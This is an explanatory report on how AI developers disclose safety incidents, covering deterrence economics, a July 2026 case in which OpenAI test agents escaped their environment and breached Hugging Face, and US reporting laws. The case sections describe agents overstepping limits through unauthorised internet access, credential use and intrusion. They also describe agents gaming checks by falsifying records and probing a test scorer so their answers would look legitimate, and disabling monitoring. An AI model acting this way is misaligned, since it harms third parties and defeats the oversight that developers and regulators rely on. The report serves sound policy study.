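# How AI developers disclose safety incidents, and whether publicity can replace legal penalties

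## What incident disclosure is and how it could deter misconduct

In artificial intelligence, incident disclosure means telling people outside a company that its AI system has caused harm or crossed a limit the company had set. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have well-established systems for reporting failures. AI developers have often disclosed theirs voluntarily, in blog posts and replies to journalists. The practice drew wide attention in July 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools, for example to browse websites or run code.

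Publishing a failure can drive away a company's customers and make investors reconsider. If the losses are large enough, they give the company a reason to prevent failures, much as a fine would, but also a reason not to disclose them. Economists who study law enforcement have a simple way to weigh these two incentives, but it requires some definitions.

### Incidents, near misses and breaches

An incident is an event in which an AI system, or a failure by its developer, caused harm or crossed a limit the developer had set. A near miss is an event in which neither happened but either foreseeably could have. For example, it is a near miss if an agent finds a password that would let it out of its test environment, but an engineer happens to stop the test before the agent uses it. If the agent uses the password, it is an incident, even if nobody outside the company is affected.

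Definitions of an incident differ. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) define incidents by harm, counting both harmful events and near misses. They call a flaw that has not yet led to any event a hazard. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cyber defence (CISA), defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. If an agent escapes its test environment and does nothing further, the escape is a control incident under the federal guidance and a near miss under Wei and Heim's definition. Two companies with identical records could therefore publish different totals just because they use different definitions.

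An ordinary cybersecurity breach targets a computer system or its data, whereas guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA describes the AI system as the source of a control incident. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to. But an agent can also cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or writing to strangers. If an outsider plants hidden instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, the guidance treats the agent as following an adversary's instructions, and so does not regard its actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

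### Who learns of an incident, and when

A developer can tell the affected party, a regulator, or the public about an incident. Telling the affected party or a regulator is called notification, and it can stay private, while telling the public is called public disclosure. The federal guidance treats informing each audience as a separate practice, and a company can do one while neglecting the others. For example, it could report an incident to a regulator in a confidential letter without informing its customers, or publish a blog post that names no victim, which may leave the victim unaware.

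The timing of a disclosure matters as much as its audience. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, distinguishes between the dates when an incident occurred, when the developer detected it, and when the developer notified someone. Publication adds a fourth date.

An invented case shows how far apart the four can be. On 3 March a developer tests an agent on a practice copy of some ordering software. The agent finds a working password for a real supplier's system and cancels forty real orders. Nobody at the developer notices until 20 April, when an engineer reads through old logs. The developer telephones the supplier on 24 April, writes to a regulator on 2 May and publishes an account on 15 June. It can truthfully say that it told the supplier within four days of learning of the problem, but the supplier did not know for 52 days why its orders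 had disappeared, and the public did not learn of the incident for 104 days.

Most of the supplier's wait came before detection. A legal deadline that starts at detection would not have shortened the wait, and it puts no pressure on a company that rarely reads its logs. A developer's claim that it disclosed an incident promptly therefore means little unless readers know which two dates it compared.

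### What the developer knows and outsiders do not

In that example, the developer had the logs, while the supplier had only a gap in its order book. This imbalance is typical. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Noam Kolt and colleagues observe that the organisations building the most advanced systems hold much of the information that governments and other companies would need to judge the risks. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, lists how the public learned of recent incidents: from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that agents had breached, and the developers themselves. The list does not include mandatory reporting, although several jurisdictions already had it.

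Criminologists call crimes that never enter the official record the "dark figure", and *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies the term to AI. It argues that outsiders cannot tell how common misbehaviour is if they see only the cases developers choose to publish. Even a complete list of incidents would not show the rate without a denominator, such as the number of test runs, because forty incidents in a thousand runs is a far higher rate than forty in ten million. *Deviant Machines* singles out a report by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, because it came from a state body and gave a denominator.

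Developers may also be unaware of some of their own incidents. According to *Deviant Machines*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, missed one of four incidents when it first searched its records, and its after-the-fact monitoring did not cover all internal use. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that soon after the July breach, AI developers identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. This could describe a company that knew and said nothing or one that had never looked, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which, though the two are morally very different.

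A developer does not always know everything about an incident. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and airliners in which air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the US aviation regulator's database and added details to another 7 per cent. Similarly, an AI system's developer, the business that builds a product on it and the people who use the product may each notice something the others missed. But if an event happens inside a developer's own test environment, the developer may be the only party with any evidence.

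### Why a company would report itself

The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offence when they expect to benefit more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. Deterrence then depends on the chance of punishment and its size. For someone indifferent to risk, only the product of the two matters, so a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 deters exactly as well as a 50 per cent chance of losing 20.

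Catching offenders costs money, whereas raising a fine costs almost nothing, so Becker's reasoning favours rare but heavy punishment when offenders are neutral towards risk or dislike it. Becker thought real offenders like risk, since they seemed to respond more to the likelihood of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. Whether companies also like risk is an open question. Either way, a punishment deters nobody if the chance of receiving it is close to zero, and a company that controls the evidence has some control over that chance.

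Two Harvard law professors extended the model to offenders who can confess. In Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, a party that admits a harmful act pays a certain sanction, r, and the authority does not investigate it. A party that stays silent faces an investigation with probability p and, if caught, pays a larger sanction, s. It reports if

r ≤ p × s

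or, in words, if reporting costs no more than the chance of being found out multiplied by the loss on being found out. Kaplow and Shavell had legal sanctions in mind. The same comparison works for a company if r and s take in every loss that follows, including lost trust, which is how an incident could cost a company dearly without any court being involved.

Suppose an AI agent damages a stranger's records, and reporting the incident would cost the developer $10 million in lost business and staff time. If the developer says nothing, there is a 20 per cent chance that a journalist or the victim will work out what happened. Discovery would then cost the developer $30 million through harm to its reputation, more than an honest report would have, because customers resent the concealment as well as the damage. The expected cost of silence is 20 per cent of $30 million, or $6 million, which is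 less than the $10 million cost of reporting.

If a legislature adds a penalty of 40 for concealing an incident, a developer that hides one and gets caught loses 70. With a one-in-five chance of discovery, the expected loss from hiding it is 14, so reporting, at a loss of 10, becomes the better choice. Any penalty above 20 would have been enough. Without a penalty, a chance of discovery above one in three would also have been enough, since a third of the original loss of 30 is 10. But where only the developer has the evidence, the chance of discovery may be far below one in five. At 2 per cent, the loss on discovery would have to exceed 500 to make reporting the better choice.

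What a developer stands to lose by reporting an incident also depends on who receives the report. A confidential notice to a regulator does not scare off customers, and it may reveal less to competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) examines the competitive risk in a theoretical model. In the model, a laboratory that publicly warns of a dangerous capability also reveals how far its research has advanced, and a rival may respond by investing sooner. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they withhold warnings more often. Adding a confidential channel can sharply reduce the rival's reaction to each warning. The model covers warnings about capabilities, so it applies to incidents only to the extent that an account of a failure also shows what the failing system could do.

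This assumes that a company knows what it has done and can estimate its chances of being caught. Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why people stay silent. The reduction in penalty for confessing may be too small, some people underestimate the danger of being caught or do not realise they have broken a rule, and others know from their own circumstances that nobody is likely to find out. A developer whose agent misbehaved on an isolated server belongs in the last group.

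### Punishing the failure without silencing the report

So far the penalty has applied only to concealment. A legislature may also want to punish the failure itself, so that developers take more care. These two aims can conflict. To show where, the table adds a fine to the example for every incident, whether the developer reported it or an outsider discovered it. The last column gives the smaller of the two expected costs, which is also the most the developer would spend to prevent the incident.

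| Rules in force | Cost of reporting | Loss if discovered | Expected cost of silence (20% chance) | Cheaper choice | What the incident costs the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation only | 10 | 30 | 6 | Silence | 6 |
| Penalty of 40 for concealment | 10 | 70 | 14 | Reporting | 10 |
| The same, plus a fine of 3 on every incident | 13 | 73 | 14.6 | Reporting | 13 |
| The same penalty, plus a fine of 10 on every incident | 20 | 80 | 16 | Silence | 16 |

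Suppose a safeguard that would prevent the incident costs 12. Under the concealment penalty alone, the developer does not buy it. Raising that penalty from 40 to 400 would make no difference, because the developer reports the incident and never pays the penalty. A fine of 3 on every incident is enough to make the safeguard worth buying. A fine of 10 makes more expensive safeguards worth buying too, but the developer then stops reporting the incidents that still happen, and other developers learn nothing from them. In this example, the developer switches from reporting to concealment at a fine of 5.

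Kaplow and Shavell's remedy is a smaller penalty for those who confess. If a developer that reports pays only 5 of the fine of 10, reporting costs it 15 and silence costs it 16, so reporting is again the less expensive choice. The right discount depends on the chance of detection. If that chance is 20 per cent and all sanctions are legal, a party that comes forward should pay a fifth of the full amount. Kaplow and Shavell observed that actual discounts were often modest even when punishment was far from certain. Lawyers call a formal discount or immunity of this kind a safe harbour. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the typical terms, under which a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it can get a reduced penalty, except in serious cases or cases of bad faith. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that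 safe harbours could make reporting systems more effective, and GovAI recommends piloting them for early, candid reports.

However, a safe harbour can only remove losses that the law imposes. In the first row of the table, the only losses from reporting are business and staff time, which a regulator cannot waive. It can still increase what a developer loses by concealing an incident, or make detection more likely. It can also accept reports in confidence, which reduces the developer's losses from reporting but gives up the publicity.

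Legal risk also discourages frank reports. A frank report sets out what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would find it as useful as a safety researcher would. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, reports that this is already a problem in cyber insurance, where companies bury the findings of their technical investigations to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence. Wei and Heim, who reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, found that few systems aim both to teach safety lessons and to hold companies to account, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. One option they discuss is to run separate systems, a voluntary one for learning and another in which citizens' reports can lead to regulatory audits.

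A duty to disclose can also discourage firms from looking for risks in the first place. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) modelled firms that can choose how much to find out about their own products. Given what a firm already knows, mandatory disclosure is better for consumers than voluntary disclosure. But a firm has more reason to investigate if it may keep bad findings to itself, so mandatory disclosure can leave everyone knowing less. In their model, this effect disappears under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm its product does whether or not it was careless. Such a firm is indifferent about revealing the risk, so the two disclosure rules have the same result. For AI, this is an argument for pairing any duty to report with a duty to monitor.

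### Substitute, complement or pre-emption

Publicity could stand in three different relations to legal penalties.

Publicity would be a *substitute* for legal penalties if the loss of trust alone made developers take about as much care, and report about as honestly, as they would under threat of a fine. Developers will report honestly only if concealed incidents are likely enough to be discovered. In the example, a developer that stays silent faces a 40 per cent chance of discovery and an expected loss of 12 even without a law, so a penalty for concealment is unnecessary. For developers to take enough care, the loss of trust must also bear some relation to the harm. If the incident costs strangers 50 and the developer only 10, the developer will spend too little on prevention, however honestly it reports afterwards. Economists have measured whether reputational losses are large enough in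 other industries, and for which kinds of harm.

Publicity and legal penalties would be *complements* if each made the other more effective. In the second row of the table, the penalty makes publicity more effective. The developer never pays the penalty of 40, but without it the developer would not report the incident, the public would not learn of it, and the developer would not suffer the reputational loss of 10. A published account can also make penalties more effective by giving a regulator evidence that it would have struggled to collect.

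*Pre-emption* concerns whether a law is made at all. Companies may publish their failures, or promise to, and so persuade people that regulation is unnecessary. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary action has this effect on environmental rules, using experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Learning about fairly modest voluntary programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. Malhotra, writing for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), said such firms try to convey that they are solving the problem themselves, so onerous rules are unnecessary. The experiments did not cover AI, but an industry with a handful of leading developers could reach near-universal participation more easily than one with thousands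 of factories.

Egorov and Harstad (2017) reach a compatible theoretical result in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*. In their model, a firm facing an active regulator restrains itself to head off public regulation, while activists continue boycotts to make regulation more likely. Self-restraint in the model saves the state administrative costs but also causes delay.

Disclosure could pre-empt legislation even if publicity does not deter misconduct. A series of candid blog posts could convince a legislature that developers have the problem under control without reducing how often their agents escape, which would leave the public with no law and no added safety. Disclosure could also build support for legislation, because many voters will first learn of the danger from a developer's own account of a failure, and some of them will want a law as a result.

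## OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, and it published a technical report on 26 August. By then, 15 state attorneys general had written to OpenAI, and California sued it in November.

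Between the admission and the technical report, OpenAI added to its account several times, and two outside research groups examined part of the evidence. Comparing the versions gives some idea of how much the public can learn from a developer's own statements, and how soon.

### Who knew what, and when

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by AI agents but not what led up to it. Nearly all the earlier dates come from OpenAI's technical report, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account for them.

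| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | One team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop | On-call staff at OpenAI |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down | OpenAI's incident responders |
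| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its notice | The public, though not who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | Neither company knows the source |
| 19 July | A third alert points to unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's incident responders |
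| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its admission | The public |

OpenAI says it privately warned Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and one day after the alert that led OpenAI to it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reported a delay of roughly ten days from the intrusion. The two accounts agree, but early press reports made the warning sound slower because they counted from the break-in rather than the alert. The longer figure matters more for Hugging Face, because the agents had been gone for a week before it learned whose they were.

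On 20 July, OpenAI told Hugging Face that its staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

Whatever US law required, OpenAI had little to gain from silence by then. Hugging Face had announced the breach and, according to The Decoder, had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were involved. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the chance of discovery was close to one, so confessing was the better choice even without a penalty for concealment. OpenAI's speed on 20 and 21 July is therefore little guide to how a developer behaves when it alone holds the evidence.

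The events of May are a better test. The OpenAI team had already seen an incident, because the agents had crossed limits that the company had set. Agents also used exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users that month, although OpenAI has no evidence of a connection to the July breach. OpenAI first told the public about the agents' messages on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, about ten weeks after its team noticed them.

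This may not have been deliberate concealment. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the 5 July alert did not know that agents had been exchanging messages, or why it mattered. One team knew, but the information did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. The leaders fixed the weaknesses they knew about, told the maker of the affected software about a flaw on 6 July, and let testing resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

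### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI (2026) first admitted the breach in a blog post on 21 July. It attributed the breach to a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available, and a more capable "pre-release" model. In a statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the breach "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026). The post did not give the date of the break-in or the date OpenAI discovered it.

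OpenAI's post suggests that the company had noticed the break-in. OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", directly after describing how the models had reached Hugging Face's servers. But the August report shows that the alert of 19 July concerned separate activity against OpenAI's own systems, and that nobody at the company connected it to Hugging Face until the next day, a week after the attack had ended.

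Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies were demanding details, and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had avoided journalists' questions the day before because the investigation was still under way. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, as saying on 21 July that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he soon made further requests. His proposals included $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence and the release of details of the hack for the industry to study.

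Those proposals would have relied on OpenAI's goodwill and created no new legal duty to publish agents' records. OpenAI repeated on 25 July that it would finish its review with outside advisers and its board-level safety committee before publishing what it had learned. It later published a report and selected quotations from the agents, and let outsiders read about 1,300 records in private, but it did not publish the full records.

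Hugging Face moved faster than OpenAI. In late July, it published a technical account of 23 printed pages, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared the two. Hugging Face gave the exact dates of the attack, and OpenAI named the software whose flaw had let the agents out, which Hugging Face had not identified. Because each company held evidence that the other lacked, neither account was complete on its own.

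OpenAI's bullet points also corrected the first version. The "pre-release" model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. The agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts in other tests. OpenAI did not name the services, but said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach. After another company, Modal Labs, became part of the story, Hugging Face also issued a correction, saying that the agents had exploited an application run by one of Modal's customers and had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure.

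At Black Hat on 5 August, OpenAI staff said the incident began in May, earlier than the company had previously reported. They also disclosed that agents had compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure after their access to Hugging Face ended on 13 July. The July post had mentioned activity in OpenAI's research environment only as a step towards Hugging Face.

The 37-page report of 26 August then set out the three alerts and what staff did after each. It also disclosed that a different unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model, had taken part in the activity on 19 July.

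OpenAI described the missed signals differently in two documents published on the same day. In the report, it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have triggered an earlier response", which admits a failure rather than just a possibility. OpenAI has not explained the difference. Outside lawyers helped run its response to the incident, and Hoefer's point about frank reports applies here, because a plaintiff would much rather quote the blog post.

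In the post, OpenAI also admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident, and that the monitors it used on much of its other work had not covered these tests. It estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably a little optimistic, because OpenAI had tuned monitors during its investigation with the incident in mind.

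Neither document explains why the team that saw the agents' behaviour in May did not get the tests stopped, or why staff let the test continue on 27 June. These questions about staff decisions matter most in judging whether the company took reasonable care. OpenAI said it was still reviewing its response processes.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also found that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents and did not answer *Fortune*'s question about them. Developers can use the test's standard instructions or write their own, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI's wording had encouraged the behaviour. Forlini found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's, with no code and none of the disturbing messages between agents that OpenAI staff had shown at Black Hat. The report does include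 an agent's short request for a missing file, and the accompanying blog post quotes several other messages.

Careful wording could also mislead people who read only a summary. OpenAI wrote that the incident had no impact on "OpenAI's customer data". Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) dropped the word "OpenAI's" and reported that the incident did not affect customer data. The same article reports Hugging Face's finding that the agents had accessed five datasets belonging to Hugging Face customers.

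### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI also let outside researchers investigate at its offices. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days there over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day that OpenAI's report appeared.

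OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files agents had exchanged. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away, or retrieve data directly from OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI selected the records. To test the selection, the reviewers drew 100 messages at random and searched the records for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in the records had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. OpenAI's first batch had been much smaller, at about 285 records. It supplied the rest after the reviewers pointed out in a draft that their data was incomplete, so in this respect the review made OpenAI disclose more than it had first offered.

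OpenAI set the review's dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the reviewers on seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what they did and why. OpenAI itself requested the question of whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded the earlier events in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's handling of the incident. The team's observation in May was too early to be covered. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July were within the review's dates, but the reviewers had no mandate to ask why staff had responded to them as they did.

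METR had recently suggested that such an investigation could cover, among other things, whether the misbehaviour was part of a broader pattern and how it had arisen in training. The agreement with OpenAI left out both questions. The question about a pattern became more pressing in November, when California alleged that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published review, except a general description of the review's scope and terms. For commercial reasons, it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version. The reviewers' one protection was that they could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They wrote that it had not, except where they had marked an omission in the text.

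METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. Its reviewers knew that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledged that this had affected judgement calls in the drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions. Reviewers who depend on an invitation have a reason to be lenient that a regulator with a right of entry does not have.

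The reviewers also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for much of the analysis, because the records were too long for three people to read in six days. They caught it making errors and judging other agents' conduct too charitably, and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

Even so, the review added details missing from OpenAI's earlier statements. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without authorisation, and about 700 of those had joined the attack. Agents had falsified entries in at least 7 per cent of the records, and all of these falsifications were apparently small trials. The review also partly filled the gap that Forlini had noticed, by summarising the agents' instructions. The agents had been told to solve each task in one specified way and warned that any other method would fail.

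The reviewers' most important correction was to OpenAI's account of the motive. In July, OpenAI had said that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. The reviewers found that, within hours of first contacting one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. For anyone who relies on tests to judge a model's safety, this attempt to deceive whoever checked the work is more worrying than stealing the solutions. OpenAI acknowledged in its 26 August post that many agents had continued the attack after finding the correct answers.

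### Attorneys general and the courts

The first official response came within two weeks of the admission. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues, from states including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to Altman. They asked OpenAI to preserve documents in 11 categories, from earlier unauthorised intrusions to staff complaints about safeguards, and warned that courts could penalise it for losing evidence. They demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers from retaliation and asked it to stop running tests of this kind until it could show they were under control.

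The letter imposed no penalty, but OpenAI's disclosure had clearly helped the attorneys general to write it. They relied on facts "already in the public record" and repeatedly quoted OpenAI's post when listing the documents they wanted. They also repeated the early explanation that the agents had been trying to steal an answer key. The METR review corrected that explanation three weeks later.

Alabama, one of the 15 states, went further and issued a subpoena. The Alabama Attorney General's press release of 24 August, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), announced an inquiry into whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. The inquiry appears to have led to no public result by early December.

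The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September under California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The group relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. If the court accepts that reasoning, a developer could not avoid liability by showing that nobody had told its agents to break in. The group wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

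Two more states then opened inquiries. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. Duball discusses the subpoena alongside a federal consumer-protection probe of several developers in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware's Department of Justice had also served a subpoena. Delaware had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier.

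California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Bonta's office accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring in its press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The suit makes a public nuisance claim and alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safety practices.

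According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. If the figures are right, a state inquiry uncovered roughly two incidents for every one that OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily. No court has tested these allegations, and the total depends on what counts as losing control.

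However, the subpoena was an inefficient way to get information. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI had responded mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted documents.

Both sides of the suit now use OpenAI's publications as evidence. In its reply, reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI cited its detailed technical report and the independent review as signs of an "extensive and transparent effort". It added that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious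 lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer. The lawyer might also notice that the gap between 80 incidents and 27 is part of the case against OpenAI.

California wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the return of money or profits gained through them, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the company and the foundation. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting each misleading statement, or each person it reached, could produce a far larger total. A court order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could also cost the company more than the fines. Neither the state's suit nor the non-profit's appears to have produced a ruling by early December 2026.

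## US reporting laws, tested on the Hugging Face breach

California has required AI developers to report certain safety incidents to the state since January 2026, six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI may still have had no duty to report the breach. Three of the four kinds of incident the law covers involve actual death, injury or catastrophic damage. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition of a reportable incident in laws that take effect in 2027, and members of Congress have proposed two bills with broader definitions.

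### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, covers "frontier developers" (archived copy in AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

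Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
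- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, so it cannot make an incident reportable.

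The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's form covers only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

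These reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot use a records request to check whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach. The Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, it must also produce an anonymised, aggregated annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

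Large frontier developers that fail to report face a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for even the smallest of them. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must report too, but the act sets no penalty if they do not.

A fine of this size adds little to the incentive to report. In the earlier worked example, it would raise the expected cost of silence from $6 million to $6.2 million, still well below the $10 million cost of public disclosure. But SB 53 requires only a confidential report. If that costs the developer $3 million, reporting is cheaper than silence with or without the fine. Confidentiality therefore encourages reporting more than the penalty does, but it leaves the public uninformed.

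### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. They shorten the deadline to 72 hours, and that period can begin earlier than in California. In New York, it begins when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the same test in a pre-signature version. Both states keep the 24-hour rule for imminent danger and exempt the reports from public records requests.

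The maximum penalty in both states is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York originally set its maximums at $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to bring the law closer to SB 53.

Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The pre-signature version requires large developers to have an audit every year from 2028 and to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. An auditor might find an incident that the developer had missed or hidden, so audits would raise the chance of discovery, which a larger fine cannot do.

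### Was the breach a critical safety incident?

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written in the days after OpenAI's admission, compares the breach with the definition that all three states share. It concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

Tampering with weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or bodily injury, and the breach injured nobody. The damage was also far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk, although the agents' conduct resembled one, because they evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack nobody had ordered.

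The remaining requirement is that the agents used deceptive techniques to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions or had simply used every available means to solve the task. A month later, METR's findings about falsified records and the attempt to fool an automated scorer were good evidence of deception. But a court would still have to decide whether a test's scorer is one of the developer's "controls or monitoring", a phrase the act does not define.

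The deception requirement might also exempt incidents in which an agent openly switches off a monitor, because the agent has subverted the monitor without deceiving anyone. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring.

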